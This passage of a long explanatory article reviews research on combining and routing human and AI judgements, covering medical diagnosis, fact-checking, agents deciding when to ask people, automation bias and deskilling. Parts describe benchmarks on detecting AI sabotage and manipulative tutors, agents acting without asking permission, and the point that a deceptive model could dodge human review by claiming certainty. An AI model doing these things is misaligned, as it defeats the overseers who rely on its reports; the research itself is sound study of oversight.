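Both judges are calibrated. Each estimates a 90% chance of disease on 100 films, of which 90 show disease, and a 20% chance on the other 50, of which 10 do. Each is right on 130 of the 150 films. On the 20 films where they disagree, averaging gives 55%, the log-odds rule gives 53%, and following the more confident judge gives 90%. None of these 20 films shows disease, but all three methods call it present, so they get only 120 films right. Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by building cases of this kind for any rule that sometimes overrules each judge.

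Calibration doesn't guarantee that the rule works, because it holds only on average across all of a judge's cases. The AI's 90% confidence is accurate across its 100 films but badly wrong on the 10 where the radiologist disagrees. Certainty is the exception, since a calibrated judge who says 100% is right on every such film, even when the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one judge the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious errors.

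The theorem does not apply when the judges are known to err independently, but nobody can guarantee that for a person and an AI. It also does not apply when a rule can be fitted to data that record both judges' answers together with the truth. A rule fitted to the 150 films would answer "no disease" whenever the judges disagree, and would get 140 right. Learning to defer also relies on such joint data, but the theorem still applies to a router that simply picks the more confident judge.

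Joint data can also limit how much an AI harms good human answers. In a method from *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), a doctor lists the diagnoses she considers possible, and the AI removes some and adds others. The final list includes each diagnosis to which the AI assigns a probability above a threshold, and the threshold depends on whether the doctor named that diagnosis. For example, her own suggestions might need 2% and new ones 30%. The hospital chooses how often the AI may drop a correct diagnosis that she listed and how often it must supply one that she missed, then uses past cases to set thresholds that meet both limits. The limits are guaranteed to hold only if future cases resemble the past ones. Someone still has to choose a diagnosis from the final list.

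### What doctors add to the models

Whether doctors have anything to add is easiest to check on cases that the models treat alike. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, sort cases into groups within which no model from a chosen family can predict who has the disease. If a doctor's answers still track the truth within a group, she must be contributing something that those models miss. The best straight-line formula based on her answer then lowers the average squared error, compared with any of those models, by at least:

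4 × (covariance between her answer and the truth)²

This figure is reduced slightly to allow for imperfect grouping. If half the patients in a group are ill and the doctor is right for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy, the covariance is 0.15 and the gain is 0.09, so the error falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the method to diagnoses of 500 chest X-rays by eight leading models and three radiologists. They tested for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis. Overall, the three radiologists did no better than the models. But among the 148 X-rays that all eight models classified as showing a collapse, the radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients who did not have one.

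This is good evidence that the radiologists add information, but weak evidence for handing them the films. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so she was right on 107 films. The second was right on 97 and the third on 107, compared with 106 for the models. When the first radiologist answered "no collapse", the probability of a collapse fell from 72% to 49%. A hospital that considers misses worse than false alarms would still not clear the patient on that evidence, though it might order another test.

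Emergency doctors have more to add than a radiologist with only the film, because they can examine the patient. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 3,617 people who came to hospital with bleeding in the digestive tract. The researchers used a standard risk score, and the nine facts about each patient that it uses, to sort patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide any further. Within these groups, doctors' decisions to admit or discharge helped predict who would come to harm. But adding those decisions to the prediction lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

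Medical diagnosis from a written case gives much stronger support for combining. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each physician or model could list several diagnoses in order. Software first matched different names for the same illness, and a simple rule then scored each diagnosis:

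score = sum, over everyone who listed it, of (weight of the judge) / (rank on that judge's list)

The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested the rule on the rest. In an invented example, the AI has a weight of 1 and lists sarcoidosis first and tuberculosis second. A physician with a weight of 0.8 lists tuberculosis first and lymphoma second. Tuberculosis scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, sarcoidosis 1 and lymphoma 0.4, so tuberculosis ranks first in the combined list, although the AI ranked sarcoidosis first.

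One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician and all five together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding more physicians raised accuracy further. The models each left the correct diagnosis off their lists in between 34% and 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually in first place.

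Models also tended to repeat one another's wrong answers more often than they repeated physicians'. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, independent mistakes usually differ from one another, while correct answers match. Yes-or-no questions lack this advantage, since two judges who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer.

Zöller and colleagues say their gains are probably an upper bound for ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may have left out common, straightforward cases. The models are also several generations old, and current ones would probably leave fewer errors for a physician to correct. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, tested a later system. The clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% or 85%, depending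 on whether the clinician or the AI went first, compared with 75% for those with the usual reference tools. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either joint score. Separate assessments alone were therefore not enough to beat the AI, but the trial did not test a rule for combining the two judgements, because the clinician still made the final decision.

### When routing is a cheaper way to combine

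The main objection to combining judgements is cost. A hospital that wants a separate human judgement on 1,000 films has to pay for 1,000 readings, while the router in the earlier example needed 150. The objection is weaker in breast screening, where many programmes already pay two people to read every mammogram and an AI could take one of their places. In most other work, a combination rule saves no human time.

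It can save time if the system asks for a human judgement only where it is likely to help. Pugnana and colleagues derive the best way to spend a limited number of questions:

ask when (expected loss of the AI alone) − (expected loss of the AI with the person's answer) > τ

Developers set the threshold τ just high enough to keep the number of questions within the budget. Routing works the same way, but compares the AI with the person alone instead of with the two combined. Developers also need to penalize questions during training. In one of the team's methods, training without a penalty left the AI poor at working alone. A penalty of 0.2 errors per question raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points when the system had to decide 90% of X-rays without help.

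For yes-or-no decisions, an ideal router does as well as any rule for combining human and AI judgements if the person answers only yes or no. When a radiologist checks a film for disease, for example, a sensible rule can only report disease whatever she says, report no disease whatever she says, or agree with her. In the first two cases her reading makes no difference, so the AI can decide alone. In the third, the hospital can simply refer the film to her.

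For example, a router trained on the 150 films would refer the 100 films to which the AI gives 90% to the radiologist and let the AI decide the other 50. The radiologist is right on all 100 and the AI is right on 40 of the 50, so the system gets 140 films right. The fitted combination rule gets the same number right, but with the router the radiologist reads only two-thirds of the films. This router refers the films on which the AI is more confident, which a router based on the AI's confidence alone would never do.

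This may explain what Pugnana and colleagues found when they tested their method on about 4,400 chest X-rays. When the simulated expert said only whether the patient was healthy, asking was no more accurate than routing. When the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions, asking was up to 5 points better, though only when the system consulted the expert on about 90% of X-rays. Each probability was the share of physicians, out of at least three, who had reported that condition, so part of the gain may have come from using more doctors' judgements.

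Routing is a poorer substitute for combining judgements when the value of a person's judgement depends on information the router lacks, such as a patient's history. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router can make the best choices only if it can distinguish the cases on which the person is better from those on which the AI is. The more detailed the person's knowledge, the more information the router needs, until it could just as well make the decision itself.

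Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time on one type of film. A radiologist is right 95% of the time when the patient's history is revealing, which it is for half the patients, and 60% of the time otherwise. Routing based only on her average of 77.5% would assign every film to the AI, so 85% of the decisions would be right. If she instead reads every film and says when the history has made her sure, her judgement can be used for that half and the AI's for the rest, which raises accuracy by 5 points to 90%. Each additional correct decision requires 20 readings, which would cost $150 to $260 at the piece rates in the radiology experiment. In the fact-checking experiment, the best combination would have added only 0.4 points to what routing achieved.

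## Are there cases where people do better, and can a system find them?

Routing can beat the AI alone only if people get some cases right that the AI gets wrong, and the router can identify enough of those cases in advance. Suppose an AI misreads 100 of 1,000 films, and radiologists would read 40 of those 100 correctly. A perfect router would send them only those 40 and raise accuracy from 90% to 94%. If the router can't tell those 40 from the rest, it will also send the radiologists films that the AI would have read better.

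The gain formula, r × (h − a), nets these effects against each other. Written out separately, with both shares measured against all cases, it becomes:

**gain over AI alone = share referred that only people get right − share referred that only the AI gets right**

A router can therefore add at most the share of all cases that only people get right, whether or not it refers them to a person. Rishub Jain, a former Google DeepMind researcher, helped to lead two studies of how much of that share a router can capture, and their results were quite different.

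### Checking sentences written by a chatbot

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the majority verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining answers that agreed with that verdict.

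The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Its human rivals were 475 people from Prolific, who had no special skill in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six of them was right on 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper puts the vote at 84.7%. The routing result doesn't depend on this figure, because it uses only the votes on referred sentences.)

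The researchers then sent people every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. There were 280 of these. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human vote on 71.3%, so the formula gives:

280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points

This matches the reported rise from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. At the participants' speed of 25 ratings an hour, each extra correct verdict took about two hours of human work. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, which implies that using one person per sentence would have gained 1 percentage point for less than a fifth of the work.

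Routing worked here because the sentences that were hard for the AI were only slightly harder for people. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 sentences than on the full set, while the human vote's was 9 points lower. The estimated gain is probably a little too high, since Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on that exact choice.

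### Help that worked until people had practised

The AI had also gathered evidence on the 280 sentences, which might help people even where its verdicts were poor. To test this, Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments, each with a group of about 72 people. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth saw a "debate" in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was not.

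Only one form of help made people significantly more accurate. It showed them the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

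The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's verdict did very well when it was right, but a wrong verdict led many of them away from correct answers. Seeing only the evidence helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The debate group scored 64.9%, slightly below the group without help, and may have ignored the long text.

Next, 264 people, enough for a majority vote, rated the sentences while seeing the evidence. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system to 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again and there was no new unassisted group to compare them with.

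A later wave supports that explanation. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing to a vote of these more practised people was 90.3% accurate, and showing them the evidence raised this to 90.5%, an insignificant difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the referred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An organisation with experienced staff should therefore not count on the 91.3%. Routing itself still helped, and its lead over the AI alone grew from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points as people improved.

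### Eight more kinds of question

In 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing on a much wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets and gave them to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to 420 people from Prolific. They dropped one dataset of factual questions from the routing test because the AI already answered 98.3% of them correctly. Of the other 1,586 questions, they used 634 to set the thresholds and a separate 952 to measure the results, which avoids the weakness in the earlier study.

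| Task | Human vote | AI alone | Best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search: facts to look up on the web | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench: reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda: is this AI tutor manipulating the user? | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
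| Web of Lies: is this assistant defending a falsehood? | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena: is this AI agent sabotaging its task? | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All 952 questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Routing added 0.4 points, or four more correct answers, three in FACTS Search and one in GPQA Diamond. If the true effect were that small, a study of this size would reach statistical significance only about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with no gain.

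The researchers tried four routing rules, after adjusting both the AI's and the people's stated confidence to match their past accuracy:

- *One threshold*: the AI decides if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise a person does.
- *Two thresholds*: a person decides if her confidence is above one cut-off and the AI's is below another.
- *Threshold and comparison*: a person decides if the AI's confidence is below a cut-off and no higher than hers.
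- *Comparison alone*: whichever of the two is more confident decides.

Only the one-threshold rule can assign a question before anyone has looked at it. The others use the person's confidence, so they sometimes collect a human answer and then discard it. Adding the person's confidence hardly helped. The one-threshold rule reached 69.2%, and both rules that combine a threshold with human confidence reached 69.3%. The researchers tested comparison alone on just the questions where the AI was least confident.

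### Why confidence missed most of the useful cases

Better routing could have gained more than 0.4 points. On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the human vote was right, so a perfect router would have been right on about 78%. People could correct roughly 29% of the AI's errors, but the rules identified very few of those correctable errors.

Of the 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident, the AI got 46 right and the human vote got 43 right. The accuracy that Xu and colleagues report for perfect routing implies that the human vote alone was right on 19 of these questions and the AI alone on 22. Sending all 122 to people would therefore have corrected 19 errors and introduced 22.

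Low confidence is a sign that the AI may be wrong, but a router needs a sign that people are more likely than the AI to be right. In FACTS Search, people got 9 of the AI's 20 least confident questions right, while the AI got 6. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AI got all 11 of its least confident questions wrong, but the human vote was also wrong on all 11.

On the three deception datasets, the AI's confidence did not even predict its own errors. A standard test pairs a question the AI got right with one it got wrong and measures how often its confidence was higher on the right answer. Across the whole benchmark, the best measure of confidence was higher on the right answer about 81% of the time. On the deception tasks, all 39 measures the researchers tried came out near 50%, which is chance. Recalibration can't fix this, because even well-calibrated confidence is no use to a router unless it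 separates right answers from wrong ones.

This is why routing gained nothing on Hidden Agenda, the one task where people beat the AI. Routing also missed a larger possible gain on SHADE-Arena, where people and the AI disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts. Whether the agent's behaviour is suspicious is a yes-or-no question, so one of them must be right whenever they disagree. A perfect router would have been right on roughly 80% of the transcripts, compared with 58% for the AI alone.

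The content of a case may be a better guide than confidence to whether people or the AI will do better. In the disagreements the researchers read, people caught AI tutors coaxing users into giving away information, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. On SHADE-Arena, people noticed frauds familiar from everyday life, and the AI noticed wrong amounts buried in routine transactions. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, whereas the AI was better at chaining several facts together.

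These patterns would be easy to turn into a router, but nobody has tested one. The researchers found them by looking back over small numbers of errors, so some may not hold for new questions.

Two forms of AI help did not solve the problem either. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy on the questions where the AI was least confident from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But about two-thirds of the extra correct answers were on questions the AI had already got right. The other method split each question into smaller ones and gave people those the AI was unsure about. It helped with chains of facts but scored zero on the deception tasks. In one case, a tutor pushed a malicious link during a conversation. The AI turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening and never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

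### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, people performed better relative to the AI on the cases where it was least confident than across all cases, and the improvement was similar in size. So the larger gain in the DeepMind study was not mainly due to a better confidence signal.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over the human vote, all cases | 7.1 points | 19.0 points |
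| AI's lead where it was least confident | −10.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Shift towards people | 17.9 points | 16.5 points |

A 17-point shift puts people ahead if they start 7 points behind, but not if they start 19 behind. This comparison is rough because the studies chose their least confident cases differently, but it suggests that a hospital should check how far its staff trail the AI overall before spending money on a better router.

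The type of question matters too. The DeepMind participants gave what amounts to a yes-or-no answer, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong AI was right. Individuals were right on 61.5% of the referred sentences that the AI got wrong. Many of the later questions had several options or an open answer, so a person could disagree with a wrong AI and still be wrong. There, individuals were right on only 19.3% of the least confident questions that the AI got wrong.

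The studies agree quite well on the most similar task, FACTS Search, which also involves checking facts on the web. Routing gained 1.6 points there, the same as in the DeepMind study, although on only 180 questions.

The later study may understate what people can add. Its participants were not experts, which matters a lot for graduate-level science. They could also use other AI tools if they did not rely on them entirely, so some may have copied the kind of mistake they were supposed to catch.

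### Agents that decide when to involve a person

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can do their own routing by choosing when to turn to a person. The simplest test is one where the person has a clear advantage. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put an agent and a person in a five-by-five maze, each with a figure to move. They succeeded if either figure reached the exit within ten turns. On each turn, the agent could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or hand over the move without a suggestion.

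The researchers varied the starting positions so that the agent's route was two moves shorter, the two routes were equally long, or the person's route was two moves shorter. They first checked how well each model solved the maze alone.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Turned to the person first: agent closer | Routes equal | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
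| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mostly when it was useful. Command R involved the person often, but regardless of who was closer. How often an agent asks for help is therefore a poor measure of whether it asks at the right time.

The result is far from showing that agents can route real work. Four of the paper's authors played the human part in all 480 games, only four models took part, and the prompt called the partner a "teammate" without saying that it was a person. The agent could also see the whole map and both figures, so it could work out who had the advantage by counting moves, whereas in most jobs an agent has to guess what the person knows.

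Agents do far worse when they first have to notice that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race without defining "quick". The agent could ask for the missing information at any time. The table shows how often it solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

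| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The benchmark also scores the questions themselves. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent closed by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. The score combines them:

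score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to close four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The best score was 57.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. The two GPT models closed between 14% and 27% of the gaps, mostly because they assumed an answer and carried on.

The drop in solved tasks overstates how poorly the agents asked questions, because an agent that closes four out of five gaps still fails the task. The benchmark also leaves out human mistakes and delays, since the "person" was another language model that gave stored answers. These models date from early 2026, and asking good questions seems trainable. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for it, the model solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

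Sometimes an agent should ask even though it is able to act, because the decision belongs to the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios of this kind, such as whether an agent told to clean up a folder may delete a file permanently. Ten models judged whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when doing the task than when judging a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

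An organisation that tests an agent by asking what it *would* refer could therefore badly overestimate how much it will refer in practice. Agreement with human judges can also mislead. A crude rule that looked for risky words agreed with three human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, although it usually missed changes in details that should have mattered, such as whether the user could undo the action. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high score doesn't prove good judgement. Models did much better with explicit instructions. When a written policy settled the right answer, the three models tested followed it in at least 97% of cases, so a firm that knows which actions need approval should write them down instead of leaving the agent to judge.

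### What stronger models will leave for people

Jain left DeepMind in May 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that wants to combine people and AI to check the behaviour of other AI systems. It has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). Its founders expect that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks, though they accept that AI alone may be the best judge of AI.

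Jain and colleagues give several reasons for that expectation. AI abilities are uneven, so a model that is better overall may still fail on particular problems that a router could find. People also define the right answer when the question is what people want. And if an AI became able to deceive its overseers, people would provide a check that does not share its aims.

The argument from preferences is strong, but it applies only to some decisions. Whether a scan shows a blood clot, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The argument from deception justifies human checks even where people are less accurate, but it is a poor reason for routing by the AI's own confidence, because a deceptive model could avoid human review by claiming to be certain. Sampura's system might call in a person when the AI is unsure, but that signal was worthless on the deception tasks, so the system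 will need a different one.

The opposing case is that a router cannot correct more errors than the AI makes, so the possible gain shrinks as the AI improves. On the dataset that Xu and colleagues dropped, perfect routing could have added at most 1.7 points. If people could correct 29% of an AI's errors however accurate it was, perfect routing would add 8.9 points to a model that is right 68.9% of the time, 1.4 points at 95% and 0.6 points at 98%. Real routers achieve only part of these gains. The fact-checking results with GPT-5.6 Sol fit this trend.

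The 29% could fall if the remaining errors are on problems too hard for anyone, or rise if they come from facts that the model never receives, such as what a patient tells the doctor. Better models may also take on harder work, where they make more mistakes. The team behind the nine-dataset study is looking for such work. According to Manifund's *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm*, its next project will collect examples of harmful AI conversations on which people and AI each score below 70%. Those examples leave many errors to correct, but a gain on them would not carry over to routine decisions that an AI already gets right 98% of the time.

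It will also become harder to measure who is right. Both studies needed a trusted answer to every question, and in the DeepMind study trained people supplied those answers. Once an AI is more accurate than the people supplying the answers, some of what is counted as AI error will be their mistakes. A router that sends those cases to people will seem to improve accuracy while making it worse.

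## How people judge when they see only the referred cases

A router's estimate of h(x), the person's chance of getting case x right, is usually based on answers people gave to an ordinary mix of cases before the router existed. Once routing starts, a radiologist sees mostly difficult films and knows that each was referred to her rather than left to the AI. If either change affects her judgement, the estimate of h will be wrong, and so will the predicted gain of r × (h − a).

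### Telling people that a case was referred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the message in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The AI correctly judged whether a picture contained an animal 97.2% of the time, and individual volunteers did so 96.1% of the time. The router referred the pictures whose AI scores fell in an uncertain middle range, about 1% of the total.

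The researchers showed 80 referred pictures to each of 198 people recruited through Prolific, without telling them that all 80 were referrals. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The two figures in the right-hand column follow from averages in the paper.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
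|---|---|---|
| Referral not mentioned | 58.4% right | about 56.5% right |
| Referral mentioned | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

Telling people that a picture had been referred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think that people took the referral as a sign that the picture was hard and concentrated more, but the study did not record how long anyone looked. Two experts who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same test, and both did better when told about the referral.

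Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate overall. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half. On that half, people who saw no message were right about 66% of the time, and seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. On the other half, people who saw no message were guessing, and seeing the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. People followed the AI most when they were unsure, and the pictures it got wrong were hard for them too.

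The message could decide whether this router is worth having. The AI is right on 57.7% of the pictures the router would refer in practice. Without a message, participants' accuracy is about 60% when weighted to the same mix of pictures, so referral would gain roughly 2 points on them. Another 3.5 points from the message would more than double that gain. The participants were new to the task, and practised volunteers would probably do better with or without a message.

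### Withholding doubtful advice from clinicians

An AI that checks a patient for several conditions can give advice on some and withhold it on others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) studied this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine American states who treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient may have any combination of the three, or none.

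Each clinician judged nine written cases drawn from 45 real patients, the first three without AI. On the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition, while 134 saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. To measure how clinicians react to a missing score, regardless of the router's quality, the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

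The table covers only the conditions that the system picked out for withholding.

| | No AI | Advice shown, mostly wrong | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated among those who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated among those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the wrong advice was withheld, clinicians stopped giving the unneeded treatments it had encouraged, but they missed as many needed treatments as colleagues who saw it. Out of every 100 patients who needed treatment, they left 11 more untreated than clinicians working without AI did. In this illness, a missed treatment may well do more harm than an unneeded one.

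Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, although they first had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or they may have thought more readily of the conditions that had scores. For example, if the AI rates heart failure as likely and gives no score for pneumonia, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for another.

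Experience with AI tools might help. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

The cases without AI always came first, so the order could explain part of the change from that baseline. The comparison between the two AI groups is sounder, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

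Reviewers would see a half-filled screen if a hospital routed one finding at a time, as in the radiology calculation, but not if the router referred all of a patient's findings together.

### Four ways a referred workload can change judgement

People do worse on referred cases partly because those cases are harder. A good router allows for this by estimating h on the cases it refers. Its estimate fails only if a radiologist would judge the same film differently in a run of hard ones, for example because she no longer sees enough normal films to keep a sense of what normal looks like. Neither experiment tested this, because nobody judged the same cases in an ordinary mix. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw only referred statements came within 0.2 points of the accuracy predicted from a full mix, but they judged eight statements at a time, so the result is weak evidence about months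 of such work.

Harder cases also take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a difficult picture takes 5 to 10 seconds and an easy one takes 1 second. At those speeds, the 1% of pictures that the router refers would take between 4% and 9% of the original hours.

Routing also changes how often the right answer is "yes" in the cases people see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show disease, and the router leaves 600 films to the AI, 4 of them with disease. The 400 films referred to radiologists include the other 96, so the rate of disease they see rises from 10% to 24%. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the films showed cancer.

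A router that clears normal films might therefore help people catch more disease, though it would probably also cause more false alarms. The evidence is indirect, because the radiologists may also have tried harder because it was plainly a test. A radiologist who knows that disease is more common in the referred films could also overcorrect. The router picked these films partly for features she can see herself, so if she raises every estimate to match the higher rate, she counts some of the evidence twice.

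Fatigue is better documented, though not in studies of routing. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 83% of the cancer-free cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine online workers whose accuracy at labelling simple photographs fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. These nine cases show that large declines happen, but not that they are common, and raters in the DeepMind study improved with practice. None of these figures show whether 150 hard films tire a radiologist more than 1,000 mixed ones, which a hospital needs to know.

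People may also look less carefully when the AI seems confident. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite two experiments that they describe as early-stage work. Doctors moved their eyes less when an AI was marking growths in the bowel, and doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent only slightly less time on a statement when they could see the AI's assessment. The danger should be lower on referred cases, because people know that the AI's confidence was low. But it returns if the AI has settled some findings on an image with high confidence and left others to the radiologist.

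### Losing the skill to judge alone

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about the operators of industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower change in which operators lose skills they don't use. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something goes wrong. These takeovers happen in unusual conditions and require more skill than routine work did. Bainbridge added that the first operators of automated plants could draw on their experience of running plants by hand, which their successors would lack. Employers may need to spend more on training as takeovers become rarer.

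This argument applies only partly to routing. Radiologists would still read difficult films every day, but they would lose practice on ordinary films, from which trainees learn what normal looks like.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

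This was a before-and-after comparison, and the introduction of AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

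Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% before it arrived. This is a reason for doubt, because the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not fall.

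Other studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

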